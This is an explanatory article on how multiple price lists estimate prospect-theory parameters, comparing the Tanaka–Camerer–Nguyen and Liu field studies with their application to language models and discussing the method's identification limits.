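# Measuring prospect-theory parameters in language models with price lists

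## What a price list measures and what prospect theory adds

A price list is a table of paired choices that economists use to measure how a person values money and chance. Each row offers an option A and an option B, and the terms shift in B's favour from one row to the next, so a typical respondent chooses A at the top, switches to B further down and stays there. Economists infer the person's preferences from the row where the switch happens. Prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes those preferences with three numbers: how quickly the value of extra money declines as amounts grow, how far a person distorts probabilities, and how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, estimated all three for Vietnamese villagers from a set of three lists.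 Researchers have since given the same lists to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, tested three commercial models and compared the results with human ones.

### A sure sum against a coin toss

The simplest price list compares a fixed gamble with a sure sum that rises from row to row. For example, option A could be a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and option B a sure sum that starts at $5 and goes up by $10 a row.

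| Row | Option A | Option B | One respondent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 or nothing, even chances | $5 | A |
| 2 | the same | $15 | A |
| 3 | the same | $25 | A |
| 4 | the same | $35 | A |
| 5 | the same | $45 | B |
| 6 | the same | $55 | B |
| 7 | the same | $65 | B |
| 8 | the same | $75 | B |

This respondent prefers the coin toss to $35 and prefers $45 to the coin toss. Her switching point, the last row in which she takes A before moving to B, is row 4. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the gamble, therefore lies between $35 and $45. (Someone who crosses back and forth between A and B has no single switching point, and no fixed preference for more money over less can produce such answers.)

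The list cannot narrow the amount down any further without smaller steps. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, count this among the format's main drawbacks, along with the risk that the framing of the table influences the answers. They also note that respondents understand the format easily and have a simple reason to answer truthfully. That reason is the payment rule, which Echenique and Prasad (2019) describe in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*. When the list is complete, the experimenter draws one row at random and carries out the respondent's choice in that row. An answer in row 4 matters only if row 4 is drawn, so the respondent does best by giving her real preference. This incentive is lost if the experimenter instead raises the sure sum only until the respondent accepts it and then stops. A respondent who sees through that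 procedure will hold out for more than her true certainty equivalent, since each refusal brings a better offer.

Accounts of the method's origin differ. Echenique and Prasad credit the first list to Hans Binswanger in 1981, whereas Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, trace it to a 1969 study by Miller and co-workers. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) report in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* that the decision theorist Peter Wakker told them such lists are as old as decision theory. All three papers attribute the format's popularity to a ten-row list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002.

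### From expected value to prospect theory

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the coin toss it is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Someone who went by expected value alone would choose the toss over a sure $45 and switch to the sure amount at $55. The respondent above switches one row earlier, so she gives up some money on average to avoid the risk, and economists call her risk averse.

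Expected utility theory, the standard model in economics, explains her choice by the way she values money. It replaces each payoff by its utility and averages the utilities. If every further dollar adds less than the one before (a concave utility function), the second $50 of the prize is worth less to her than the first, and a sure sum below $50 can match the gamble. A common formula gives a gain x the utility x^(1−σ), where σ measures the curvature: at σ = 0 utility is a straight line, and above 0 extra money has diminishing value. The certainty equivalent C then solves

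C^(1−σ) = 0.5 × 100^(1−σ).

A certainty equivalent of $45 gives σ = 0.13, and one of $35 gives σ = 0.34. If expected utility theory is right, switching after row 4 therefore puts σ between those values.

People violate expected utility theory in systematic ways. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave two problems to 156 money managers at a workshop, with payoffs that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $75,000 after a large rise, nothing after a middling result and $25,000 otherwise. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid in that last case, and 77% preferred the bet on $75,000. No curvature of utility can explain this switch, because under expected utility theory a payment common to both options cannot affect the choice between them. The managers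 seem to have valued certainty in itself, an effect already central to the 1979 paper, *Prospect Theory*.

Prospect theory changes the standard model in three places. Diminishing value now applies to gains and losses as measured from a reference point, usually the respondent's present position, where the standard model applies it to final wealth. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. And each value is multiplied by a decision weight that can differ from the probability. Jia and colleagues use the same formulas as the Vietnamese study. The first is the value function:

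v(x) = x^(1−σ) for a gain x,

v(x) = −λ(−x)^(1−σ) for a loss x.

With the illustrative values σ = 0.3 and λ = 2, a gain of $50 has the value 50^0.7 = 15.5 and a gain of $100 has the value 100^0.7 = 25.1, so doubling the gain multiplies its value by about 1.6. A loss of $50 has the value −2 × 50^0.7 = −30.9, where the factor of 2 is λ, the loss-aversion parameter.

For the decision weights the formula comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

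w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

At α = 1 the function returns the probability unchanged. At α = 0.7 a chance of 10% gets the weight 0.166, one of 50% gets 0.461 and one of 90% gets 0.813, so the respondent overweights small chances and underweights large ones. For any α, the weight equals the probability at 1/e, about 37%, because −ln p is 1 there and 1 raised to any power is 1. Prelec derived the function from axioms, and it fits the earlier empirical estimates he cites, in which the weight equals the probability at about one third.

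The last ingredient is a rule for putting values and weights together. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller gain y, the value is

v(y) + w(p) × (v(x) − v(y)).

The respondent values a gamble by taking the value of the smaller prize and adding the weighted increase in value from winning the larger one. If the gamble pays $100 with a 10% chance and $20 otherwise, and σ = 0.3 and α = 0.7, the smaller prize contributes 8.1 and the increase contributes 0.166 × 17.0 = 2.8. The total is 11.0, which is the value of a sure $30.61. She would therefore pay more than the gamble's expected value of $28, even though money has diminishing value for her, because she overweights the 10% chance. With α = 1, which removes the probability weighting, her certainty equivalent would be $26.21. Tversky and Kahneman stress that attitudes to risk come from the value function and the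 weighting function jointly.

When one outcome is a gain and the other a loss, each gets its own weight, and the value of the bet is w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where q is the probability of the loss y. An even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 has a value of 0.461 × 25.1 − 0.461 × 30.9 = −2.7, so the respondent refuses the bet even though it would earn her $25 on average. At λ = 1 the value is +4.5 and she accepts. Tversky and Kahneman's later version of the theory allows different weighting functions for gains and losses, but Jia and colleagues use the same one for both.

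### One switching point, many explanations

Under these formulas the certainty equivalent of the coin toss is

C = 100 × w(0.5)^(1/(1−σ)).

The list contains no losses, so it cannot measure loss aversion, λ. An early switch to the sure sum can mean that money has diminishing value for the respondent, or that she underweights an even chance of winning. A single interval for C is therefore consistent with a range of combinations of σ and α.

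More rows of the same kind would shrink the interval, but the band would remain. A different kind of list does not automatically help either, as the most widely used one shows. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) keeps the prizes fixed and varies the probabilities. Option A, the safe one, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in both options in row 1 and rises by ten percentage points a row until it reaches 100%. Expected value favours A by $1.17 in the first row and B by $1.85 in the last. B's expected value first exceeds A's in row 5, so a risk-neutral respondent makes four safe choices. Because B is the risky option, a risk-averse respondent switches late on this list, rather than early as on the list of sure sums.

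Holt and Laury translated the number of safe choices into an interval for the curvature, which they call r and define in the same way as σ above. Four safe choices mean a value between −0.15 and 0.15, five mean 0.15 to 0.41 and six mean 0.41 to 0.68. Nine or more mean a value above 1.37, a class they labelled "stay in bed". About two thirds of their respondents made more than four safe choices, even at these small stakes.

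The translation takes undistorted probabilities for granted. Drichoutis and Lusk wrote down the condition for a safe choice without that assumption:

w(p) / (1 − w(p)) < (u(1.60) − u(0.10)) / (u(3.85) − u(2.00)).

The left side of the condition contains only the weighting of probabilities and the right side only the utility of money, so we can't tell from one switching row which side produced it. In their example, which uses an older weighting formula than Prelec's, a respondent has linear utility but distorts probabilities about as much as people in published experiments do. She makes five safe choices, which would be read as mild risk aversion from curved utility, even though her utility is linear. The list also reveals little about the utility of money, because the condition contains only four prizes, and therefore two utility differences, compared with ten different probabilities.

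Applying the formulas to three invented respondents makes the difficulty plain:

| σ | α | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss | Switching point, sure sums | Safe choices, Holt–Laury list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1 | $43.38 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | $43.49 | 4 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 0.3 | $44.29 | 4 | 5 |

Extra money has diminishing value for the first respondent, constant value for the second and increasing value for the third, yet all three give the same answers in all eighteen rows of the two lists. The experimenter can't determine even the sign of σ without picking gambles on which such people would choose differently.

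Drichoutis and Lusk's remedy was a second ten-row list that holds every chance at 50% and varies the money. It has 22 different payoffs and only one decision weight, w(0.5), so it is informative about utility, whereas the Holt–Laury list is informative about weighting. They gave both lists to 100 Greek students and found that using the two together improved predictions of a separate set of choices.

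### What the utility formula contributes

Even with undistorted probabilities, an estimate of σ depends on the power formula x^(1−σ). Under that formula, multiplying all the prizes by the same number would leave the switching row unchanged. When Holt and Laury multiplied them by 20, 50 and 90 and paid in cash, respondents made more safe choices, so Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible formula.

Goeree and García-Pola go further and argue that the list cannot measure risk aversion under any such formula. If the utility of the worst prize is set at 0 and that of the best at 1, only the utilities of the two middle prizes are unknown. A given number of safe choices limits this pair of utilities to a region. The power formula allows only the pairs on a single curve through that region, and the analyst reads r off the curve. But each region also contains utilities that are neither concave nor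 convex. For instance, someone might value the two middle prizes almost equally, and both very differently from the best and worst prizes. Such a person can make any number of safe choices.

To find out whether this matters in practice, they devised a test that needs no utility formula. Under expected utility theory, a person with concave utility prefers any gamble to a more spread-out version with the same average. One of their gambles gave a 21% chance of $1, a 16% chance of $16 and a 63% chance of $21. It had two alternatives, both with the same $16 average. The first removed the $16 prize and divided its chance between $1 and $21. The second removed the $21 prize and divided its chance between $16 and $38.50. Under the theory, a person who rejects both alternatives has concave utility over the four prizes, whatever its exact shape. The 72 participants faced six such gambles and also a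 Holt–Laury list with prizes about ten times the original ones.

On the price list, 69.4% of respondents made five or more safe choices, which matches the usual finding that most people are risk averse. In the test, only 29.6% of the answers were concave. The number of safe choices had no detectable relation to concavity (p = 0.64). Among respondents classed as risk averse on the list, 29.7% of the answers were concave, almost the same as the overall rate.

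The result undermines the usual reading of the list, though it does not establish the shape of these people's utility. Random answering would have produced 25% concave answers. The overall pattern differed clearly from chance, but some carelessness would still have weakened any correlation, and 72 people is a small sample. More seriously, the test identifies concavity only if people do not distort probabilities, and only two of the 72 answered all six gambles in the same way, as expected utility theory requires. Probability weighting may well have driven part of the behaviour in both tasks. Prospect theory allows for such weighting, but the objection about the formula still applies, because the estimates for language models also rest on x^(1−σ), and a σ of 0.3 has its meaning only within that family of curves.

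### A language model as respondent

A language model produces an answer by sampling. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same price list can therefore get different answers on different occasions, and an experimenter can repeat it as often as the budget allows. Jia and colleagues gave the lists to each model 300 times and treated each query as a separate human subject with fixed parameters. But 300 runs of one model are repeated draws from a single system, so the spread of their answers does not reflect differences in age, income and temperament, as it can with 300 villagers.

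A person has a reason to answer a price list truthfully because one row is drawn at random and paid out. A model is not paid, so every dollar in the table is hypothetical. For people, real payment makes a difference once the stakes are high. In Holt and Laury's experiment, about 40% of respondents made six or more safe choices at the original small stakes, which were paid in cash. With prizes twenty times as large, the share was again about 40% when the prizes were imaginary, but 62% when they were paid. (Most respondents had done the imaginary version first, and critics later objected that the order of the tasks could have biased the results, although sessions with only one of the large-stakes versions showed no such bias.) A model has no paid condition against which to check the unpaid one. Its σ, α and λ summarise which options it names when it reads a table of gambles, and only further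 experiments can show whether they also predict what it does in other tasks.

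## How two lists separate curvature from probability weighting

A range of combinations of curvature and probability weighting fits the same answers on a single price list. To narrow the range substantially, an experimenter needs a second list on which overweighting small probabilities has the opposite effect. Tanaka and colleagues built such a pair, lists 1 and 2, for their study in Vietnam. A third list, which includes losses, then measures loss aversion.

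### The experiment in nine villages

Tanaka and colleagues wanted to know whether attitudes to risk and delay help explain why some people remain poor, so they needed to measure the preferences of people whose incomes they already knew. A 2002 survey of living standards had covered 25 households in each of 279 rural villages. In July and August 2005, the researchers went to nine of these villages, five in the south and four in the north, where local officials invited one person from each surveyed household. Of the 181 people who took part, about 8% were illiterate, and research assistants explained the tasks to them aloud.

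A session lasted about four hours and also included a trust game and choices between earlier and later payments. Participants earned an average of 174,141 dong from the three tasks, about $11 at the time, or six to nine days' wages for casual unskilled labour. For the price lists, the experimenters drew one of 35 numbered balls from a bingo cage to select a row. They then put ten balls back in the cage and played the gamble the participant had chosen in that row. In list 1, for instance, option A paid its higher prize on balls 1 to 3, and option B only on ball 1.

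Participants named the question in each list at which they would switch from A to B, rather than making 35 separate choices. They could also choose B from the first row or stay with A to the end, and the instructions gave an example of each so that nobody felt obliged to switch. Liu (2013), in *Time to Change What to Sow*, used the same method with Chinese cotton farmers, whose record sheet had blanks for the last row where they chose A and the first row where they chose B. Allowing at most one switch reduces each list to one number, but it also hides whether a participant would have moved back and forth between A and B if asked row by row.

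### The payoffs in lists 1 and 2

Option A and the probabilities stay the same through all 14 rows of a list. Only option B's higher prize changes. The lists that Jia and colleagues gave to language models have the same design but smaller numbers.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| List 1, villagers (thousand dong) | 30% chance of 40, otherwise 10 | 10% chance of 68 to 1,700, otherwise 5 |
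| List 1, language models | 30% chance of 20, otherwise 5 | 10% chance of 34 to 850, otherwise 2 |
| List 2, villagers (thousand dong) | 90% chance of 40, otherwise 30 | 70% chance of 54 to 130, otherwise 5 |
| List 2, language models | 90% chance of 20, otherwise 15 | 70% chance of 27 to 65, otherwise 2 |

The higher prize of option B grows slowly at first and then in large steps, especially in list 1:

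| Row | List 1, villagers | List 1, models | List 2, villagers | List 2, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 34 | 54 | 27 |
| 3 | 83 | 41 | 58 | 29 |
| 4 | 93 | 46 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 | 125 | 62 | 65 | 32 |
| 7 | 150 | 75 | 68 | 34 |
| 8 | 185 | 92 | 72 | 36 |
| 9 | 220 | 110 | 77 | 38 |
| 10 | 300 | 150 | 83 | 41 |
| 14 | 1,700 | 850 | 130 | 65 |

The models' payoffs are half the villagers' figures, with any leftover half unit dropped. Halving alone makes no difference under the power formula, but dropping the half unit does, mainly because it lowers B's smaller prize from 2.5 (which Liu kept) to 2, and B pays that prize nine times out of ten in list 1.

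The rounding changes the row in which B's expected value first exceeds A's. In the villagers' version of list 1, A's expected value is 7.7 thousand dong higher in the first row, and B first comes out ahead in row 7. In the models' version, this happens in row 8. In the villagers' version of list 2, B has the higher expected value in every row, by 0.3 thousand dong at the top and 53.5 thousand at the bottom. In the models' version, the two options tie at 19.5 in the first row, and B is ahead from row 2. Anyone who chooses A after the first row of list 2 therefore gives up money on average.

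### Opposite effects of the same weighting

In both lists B is the riskier option, with a higher top prize and a lower bottom prize than A. If a respondent values each extra unit of money less than the last, B's top prize must rise further before it makes up for the risk. Curvature therefore delays the switch to B in both lists.

Probability weighting moves the switch point in opposite directions in the two lists. In list 1, B offers a 10% chance of a large prize, and a respondent who overweights small chances finds that attractive and switches to B early. In list 2, B offers a 70% chance of its top prize. The same respondent underweights large chances, so she finds B less attractive and switches late.

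Four invented respondents show the size of these effects. The table lists the option B prizes at which each respondent finds A and B equally good. These prizes are calculated by applying the value and weighting formulas to the models' payoffs and are not published estimates. The switching point is again the last row in which the respondent takes A.

| σ | α | Prize at indifference, list 1 | Switching point | Prize at indifference, list 2 | Switching point |
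|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 77 | 7 | 27.0 | tie in row 1 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 57 | 5 | 28.6 | 2 |
| 0.305 | 1 | 139 | 9 | 29.7 | 3 |
| 0.305 | 0.81 | 91 | 7 | 32.2 | 6 |

The first respondent chooses by expected value. In list 1, option A is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5, and B is worth the same when its prize is 77, since 0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.5. Adding curvature of 0.305 raises the prize at which B matches A from 77 to 139 in list 1 and from 27 to 29.7 in list 2. The effect is larger in list 1 because B's prize there is several times the size of A's, and curvature reduces the value of the largest amounts most.

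The last respondent has the same curvature but also weights probabilities, with α = 0.81. In list 1, her weight for B's 10% chance rises to 0.140, while her weight for A's 30% chance rises only to 0.313, so she needs a prize of 91 from B instead of 139. In list 2, her weight for 70% falls to 0.648 and her weight for 90% falls to 0.851. Both options lose value, but A loses little because its two prizes, 20 and 15, are close together. When B's prize is 30, the weighting lowers B's value by 0.47 and A's by 0.07, so the prize she needs from B rises from 29.7 to 32.2.

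The first and last respondents both switch after row 7 of list 1, even though only one is risk-neutral, so that list doesn't distinguish them. On list 2, the first respondent chooses B from row 2 at the latest, while the last chooses A through row 6.

### The lookup table

To turn switching rows into parameters, Tanaka and colleagues printed a table of the combinations of curvature and weighting that fit each possible switch. Their notation needs converting. They use σ for the exponent itself, so that a σ of 0.7 in their paper is a curvature of 0.3, and they number a switch by the first row in which the participant takes B. Their own example is a participant who switches at the seventh question in both lists, which means that she takes A through row 6. For each value of α, the table then gives one curvature that explains the answer on list 1 and one that explains the answer on list 2:

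| α | σ that fits list 1 | σ that fits list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

For list 1, a higher α requires a lower σ. A respondent who does not overweight the 10% chance has less reason to switch early, so only a lower curvature can explain why she switched as early as she did. For list 2, σ and α rise together. The two columns give the same σ at α = 0.7, so the respondent's estimates are σ = 0.3 and α = 0.7.

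The whole table follows a pattern that Tanaka and colleagues do not spell out. If s₁ and s₂ are the last rows in which a respondent takes A on lists 1 and 2, then every entry agrees with

σ = (s₁ + s₂ − 6) / 20,

α = (14 + s₁ − s₂) / 20.

Curvature depends on the sum of the two rows and probability weighting on their difference. Switching one row later on either list raises σ by 0.05. One row later on list 1 also raises α by 0.05, and one row later on list 2 lowers it by the same amount. (The pattern holds for the villagers' payoffs and for the range of values in the printed table. It becomes less exact at the extremes.)

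Under the second formula, a respondent who does not distort probabilities has α = 1 and must switch six rows later on list 1 than on list 2. A respondent who names the same row on both lists gets α = 0.7, whichever row it is. If that row is exactly halfway down, the estimate of σ is 0.4. The two lists look alike, with 14 rows each and only one number changing, so someone who has just answered "row 7" on the first may well answer "row 7" on the second out of habit. The method cannot distinguish this habit from a tendency to overweight small chances.

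### From two inequalities to a midpoint

The lookup table is a rounded version of a calculation that Liu sets out in full for the same pair of answers. The participant took A in row 6 of list 1, where B's higher prize was 62.5 yuan, and took B in row 7, where it was 75 yuan. Each choice gives an inequality:

5^(1−σ) + w(0.3) × (20^(1−σ) − 5^(1−σ)) > 2.5^(1−σ) + w(0.1) × (62.5^(1−σ) − 2.5^(1−σ)),

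5^(1−σ) + w(0.3) × (20^(1−σ) − 5^(1−σ)) < 2.5^(1−σ) + w(0.1) × (75^(1−σ) − 2.5^(1−σ)).

The left side is the value of A, which is the same in both rows, and the right side is the value of B. List 2 gives two more inequalities, with prizes of 32.5 and 34 yuan for B. All four hold only if σ lies between 0.26 and 0.35 and α between 0.66 and 0.74. As in the Vietnamese study, Liu rounds the midpoint of each interval to one decimal place, which again gives σ = 0.3 and α = 0.7.

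Jia and colleagues apply the same procedure to language models. They begin with wide intervals for σ and α, narrow them until the remaining values satisfy the inequalities from both switches, and report the midpoints. They then use these estimates in the calculation for the third list.

With the models' payoffs, however, the same two answers give slightly different estimates. Solving the inequalities with a lower prize of 2 for B puts σ between about 0.19 and 0.31, with a midpoint of 0.25 rather than 0.3. It puts α between about 0.65 and 0.76, with a midpoint still close to 0.7. Reading the models' answers off the original table would therefore overstate curvature by about 0.05 in this case. This error is small for one respondent, but it would affect all the models in the same direction and carry over into any comparison with villagers or farmers.

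In one respect, the two intervals also make the result look less precise than it is. They define a rectangle, but the combinations of σ and α that satisfy all four inequalities form a small tilted diamond inside it, with corners near the middles of the rectangle's sides. A σ of 0.30 and an α of 0.75 each fit the answers when paired with some other value, but not when paired with each other. The midpoint is near the centre of the diamond, so it is a reasonable summary, though every point in the diamond fits the answers equally well.

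A more serious limitation is that the two lists leave no data for checking the estimates. Two switching rows determine two parameters, and Tanaka and colleagues designed the lists so that any combination of answers would correspond to some interval of values. A careless respondent's estimates therefore look just as precise as a careful one's. An experimenter would need to add lists or repeat the same ones to test whether the formulas describe a respondent at all.

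### Respondents who stay with one option

The diamond closes only if the respondent switches within each list. Someone who takes A in all 14 rows provides one inequality for that list instead of two, which leaves the region open on one side. For example, with the models' payoffs, the answers of a respondent who takes A in every row of list 1 and through row 6 of list 2 fit σ = 0.7 with α = 1.15 and σ = 0.9 with α = 1.4 equally well. An interval without an upper end has no midpoint, so the analyst has to choose an upper end.

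Liu writes that she chose these bounds arbitrarily, as Tanaka and colleagues had done. In the formula, σ must be below 1 for larger gains to be worth more than smaller ones, but α has no such limit. At σ = 1, x^(1−σ) equals 1 for every gain, so a prize of 850 is worth no more than a prize of 2. Above 1, smaller prizes would be worth more than larger ones.

These respondents may also have misunderstood the task. In Liu's sample, 7.6% of the farmers chose only A or only B on all three lists, and farmers with more education were less likely to do so. She therefore repeated her main analysis without the 7.6%, and the relation between risk aversion and the farmers' real decisions became stronger.

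### What villagers and farmers answered

The Vietnamese participants' curvature averaged 0.41 in the south and 0.37 in the north, and their α averaged 0.74 in both regions. By these estimates, money has clearly diminishing value for them, and they overweight small chances. The mean α differs from 1 at the 1% significance level, and Tanaka and colleagues conclude that prospect theory describes the villagers better than expected utility theory does.

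Liu ran the experiment in 2006 with cotton farmers in four Chinese provinces. Of the 320 farmers she surveyed, 315 took part, and they earned 30 yuan on average, about a day's wage. The average surveyed farmer was about 50 years old and had seven years of schooling. The participants' mean curvature was 0.48 and their mean α was 0.69. The Vietnamese study quotes an earlier version of these results and calls them reasonably close to its own, but it compares Liu's 0.48 with its own exponents. Under the definition in Liu's final paper, 0.48 is the curvature and the matching exponent is 0.52. The mistake is easy to overlook because these two numbers are so close, but with a curvature of 0.2 it would make a mildly risk-averse respondent look strongly risk-averse.

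Liu's averages have become the human benchmark for language models. The "human sample" row in Jia and colleagues' results contains 0.48 and 0.69, along with Liu's average for loss aversion. Describing a model's σ as close to or far from the human value therefore means comparing it with the average for middle-aged cotton farmers who played for real money in 2006.

The similar results from the two countries could also arise from random answers. If participants picked their switching rows at random, with each of the 15 possible answers on a list equally likely, they would on average take A through row 7 of both lists. By the formulas above, their estimates would average σ = 0.4 and α = 0.7, which is almost identical to the Vietnamese result and close to the Chinese one. Random answers would also produce a mean α significantly below 1 in a sample of this size. The averages are therefore not evidence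 that people overweight small chances, and similar estimates from a model are not evidence that it has human-like preferences.

The relation between the answers and other facts about the respondents is better evidence that the answers carry information. In Vietnam, older and more educated villagers had higher curvature, although all the characteristics together explained only 6 to 7% of the variation. The Chinese study tests this more strongly by comparing the answers with a decision that affected the farmers' livelihoods. All the farmers adopted a genetically modified cotton that resists the bollworm, a common pest, between 1993 and 2004. Liu estimates that a farmer with σ = 1 was 31% less likely to adopt it at any given time than a farmer with σ = 0. Farmers who overweighted small chances adopted earlier, possibly because they gave more weight to the small probability of a severe infestation.

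Blind answers would not predict when a farmer changed his seed. But Liu measured the preferences after the adoption decisions, so experience with the new cotton might have changed them. The result for curvature was also no longer significant when she used a statistical model with fewer assumptions about timing, while the result for probability weighting held up.

### What the power and Prelec formulas contribute

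The answers to lists 1 and 2 depend on four decision weights, those for chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Two switching rows are too few to determine four weights as well as the value of money. Prelec's formula solves this by making all four weights depend on a single number, α, so a respondent who overweights a 10% chance must also underweight a 70% chance by a corresponding amount. The two lists can separate σ from α only because the formula links the weights in this way.

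This assumption does not hold for a respondent who values money linearly (σ = 0) but is pessimistic about every gamble. Suppose she gives chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% weights of 0.07, 0.21, 0.55 and 0.80, all below the true probabilities. (These are Prelec's weights for α = 0.8, each raised to the power 1.35.) With the models' payoffs, she is indifferent at prizes of about 87 in list 1 and 32.7 in list 2, so she switches after rows 7 and 6, as did the respondent with σ = 0.305 and α = 0.81. The interval method would put her σ between 0.25 and 0.36 and her α between 0.70 and 0.82, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that money has diminishing value for her and that she overweights small chances.

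The estimates are right that she avoids risk, and more so in list 2 than an expected-value maximiser would, but the reason they imply is wrong. This error may hardly matter for predicting her choices in similar gambles. It would matter in a task with other probabilities or with no risk at all, where the prediction would depend on σ alone.

Liu checked how much her conclusions depended on the formulas. She divided the farmers into 18 groups by their switching rows on the three lists, without calculating any parameters, and found that the groups still differed in when they adopted the new cotton. She then added the groups to a statistical model that already contained σ, α and loss aversion, and they did not improve it significantly. The three parameters therefore seem to capture most of the information about adoption in the farmers' answers. That supports using them to summarise a respondent's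 choices. But σ and α would summarise a pessimist's choices too, so the test does not show whether σ measures the value of money and α the weighting of chances.

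## How the third list measures loss aversion

Lists 1 and 2 contain only gains, so the answers to them reveal nothing about loss aversion, λ. List 3 adds the losses. Each option is now an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, and the respondent again names the last row in which she takes A. Jia and colleagues gave the language models these amounts:

| Row | A: win | A: lose | B: win | B: lose | Expected value, A minus B |
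|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $2 | $15 | $10 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $2 | $2 | $15 | $10 | −$2.50 |
| 3 | $0.50 | $2 | $15 | $10 | −$3.25 |
| 4 | $0.50 | $2 | $15 | $8 | −$4.25 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $4 | $15 | $8 | −$5.25 |
| 6 | $0.50 | $4 | $15 | $7 | −$5.75 |
| 7 | $0.50 | $4 | $15 | $5 | −$6.75 |

On the first two lists only B's higher prize changes. On the third list B's win stays at $15 and the other three amounts change, always in B's favour. A has the higher expected value only in row 1, and from row 3 on it loses money on average. Someone who still takes A in row 6 gives up an average gain of $4 and accepts an average loss of $1.75, because she could lose $7 on B but only $4 on A.

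### From a switching row to λ

Write r for 1−σ and w for the decision weight of a 50% chance. Option A then has the value

w × (A's win)^r − w × λ × (A's loss)^r,

and B has the same formula with its own amounts. Every win and every loss on the list has a 50% chance, so w appears in all four terms and cancels when the two options are equally good. What remains is

λ = (B's win^r − A's win^r) / (B's loss^r − A's loss^r).

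The numerator is the value that B adds if the respondent wins, and the denominator is what B adds to the loss before multiplying by λ. She takes A if her λ is above this threshold and B if it is below. In row 4 with σ = 0, B adds $14.50 to the win and $6 to the loss, so she takes B only if a lost dollar counts for less than 14.5/6 = 2.42 times as much as a dollar won.

The same calculation for all seven rows gives these thresholds:

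| Row | Models' payoffs, σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | Villagers' payoffs, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 2.42 | 2.24 | 2.31 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 3.63 | 3.82 | 4.32 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 4.83 | 4.90 | 5.43 | 4.83 |
| 7 | 14.50 | 13.41 | 14.08 | 9.67 |

A respondent with σ = 0 who chooses A in rows 1 through 4 and B from row 5 on has a λ between 2.42 and 3.63. The estimate is again the midpoint of the interval, here 3.02.

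### How much an error in σ matters

Probability weighting has dropped out of the formula, but curvature has not. The analyst has to take σ from lists 1 and 2 and carry it over, along with any error in it. Tanaka and colleagues point out that list 3 alone does not determine λ for this reason, and they chose its payoffs so that λ would take similar values whatever σ is. The midpoints show how well this worked:

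| Last row with A | λ at σ = 0 | λ at σ = 0.5 | λ at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 3.02 | 3.03 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 4.36 | 4.88 |
| 6 | 9.67 | 9.16 | 9.76 |

Even a large error in σ barely changes the estimate of λ for a switch in the middle of the list. The first two lists can make a pessimistic respondent with σ = 0 appear to have σ = 0.3. If she switches after row 4 on list 3, this error lowers her estimated λ only from 3.02 to 2.97. The effect is larger at the ends of the list, where the same error lowers the estimate from 1.00 to 0.88 for a switch after row 1 and from 9.67 to 9.16 for a switch after row 6, but both changes are small compared with the width of the intervals.

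### Uneven steps

With σ = 0, the interval for λ is 0.19 wide for a switch after row 2 and 0.60 wide for a switch after row 3. The list therefore has its finest steps between about 1.6 and 2.4, and much coarser steps outside that range. This placement is sensible because Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and the Vietnamese average was 2.63.

Someone who maximises expected value has a λ of 1, switches after row 1 and gets an estimate of 1.00. Everyone else with σ = 0 and a λ between 0.38 and 1.63 gets the same estimate, including people who weigh losses one and a half times as heavily as gains. The estimate is the midpoint of this interval, and with a higher σ it falls below 1, which would mean that losses count for less than gains. The lowest λ that Jia and colleagues report for any model is 0.73, for GPT-4 Turbo. The formula gives this value for a switch after row 1 with σ = 0.855.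 The interval in that case runs from 0.16 to 1.29, so the answer is also consistent with a λ of 1.

Estimates are less precise at the other end of the list. A switch after row 6 puts λ anywhere between 4.83 and 14.50 (at σ = 0). The midpoint of 9.67 gives almost no information about where λ lies in that range, but it strongly affects averages. Switching after row 6 instead of row 5 raises a run's estimated λ by 5.4, more than seven times the difference between switching after row 2 and after row 1. No single answer produces an estimate between roughly 5 and 9, so an average in that gap, such as the 6.32 reported for Claude 3 Opus, must come from a mixture of different answers.

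The coarse top interval also inflates the average of random answers. The models had to name a row from 1 to 6. If a model picked one at random each time, its λ would average about 3.5 at σ = 0.5, close to the average of 3.47 for Liu's farmers. The farmers could also choose A in every row or B in every row, and their payoffs were slightly different, so I would not draw conclusions from how close the match is. Still, a model with an average λ near 3.5 need not have human-like loss aversion, or any preference at all.

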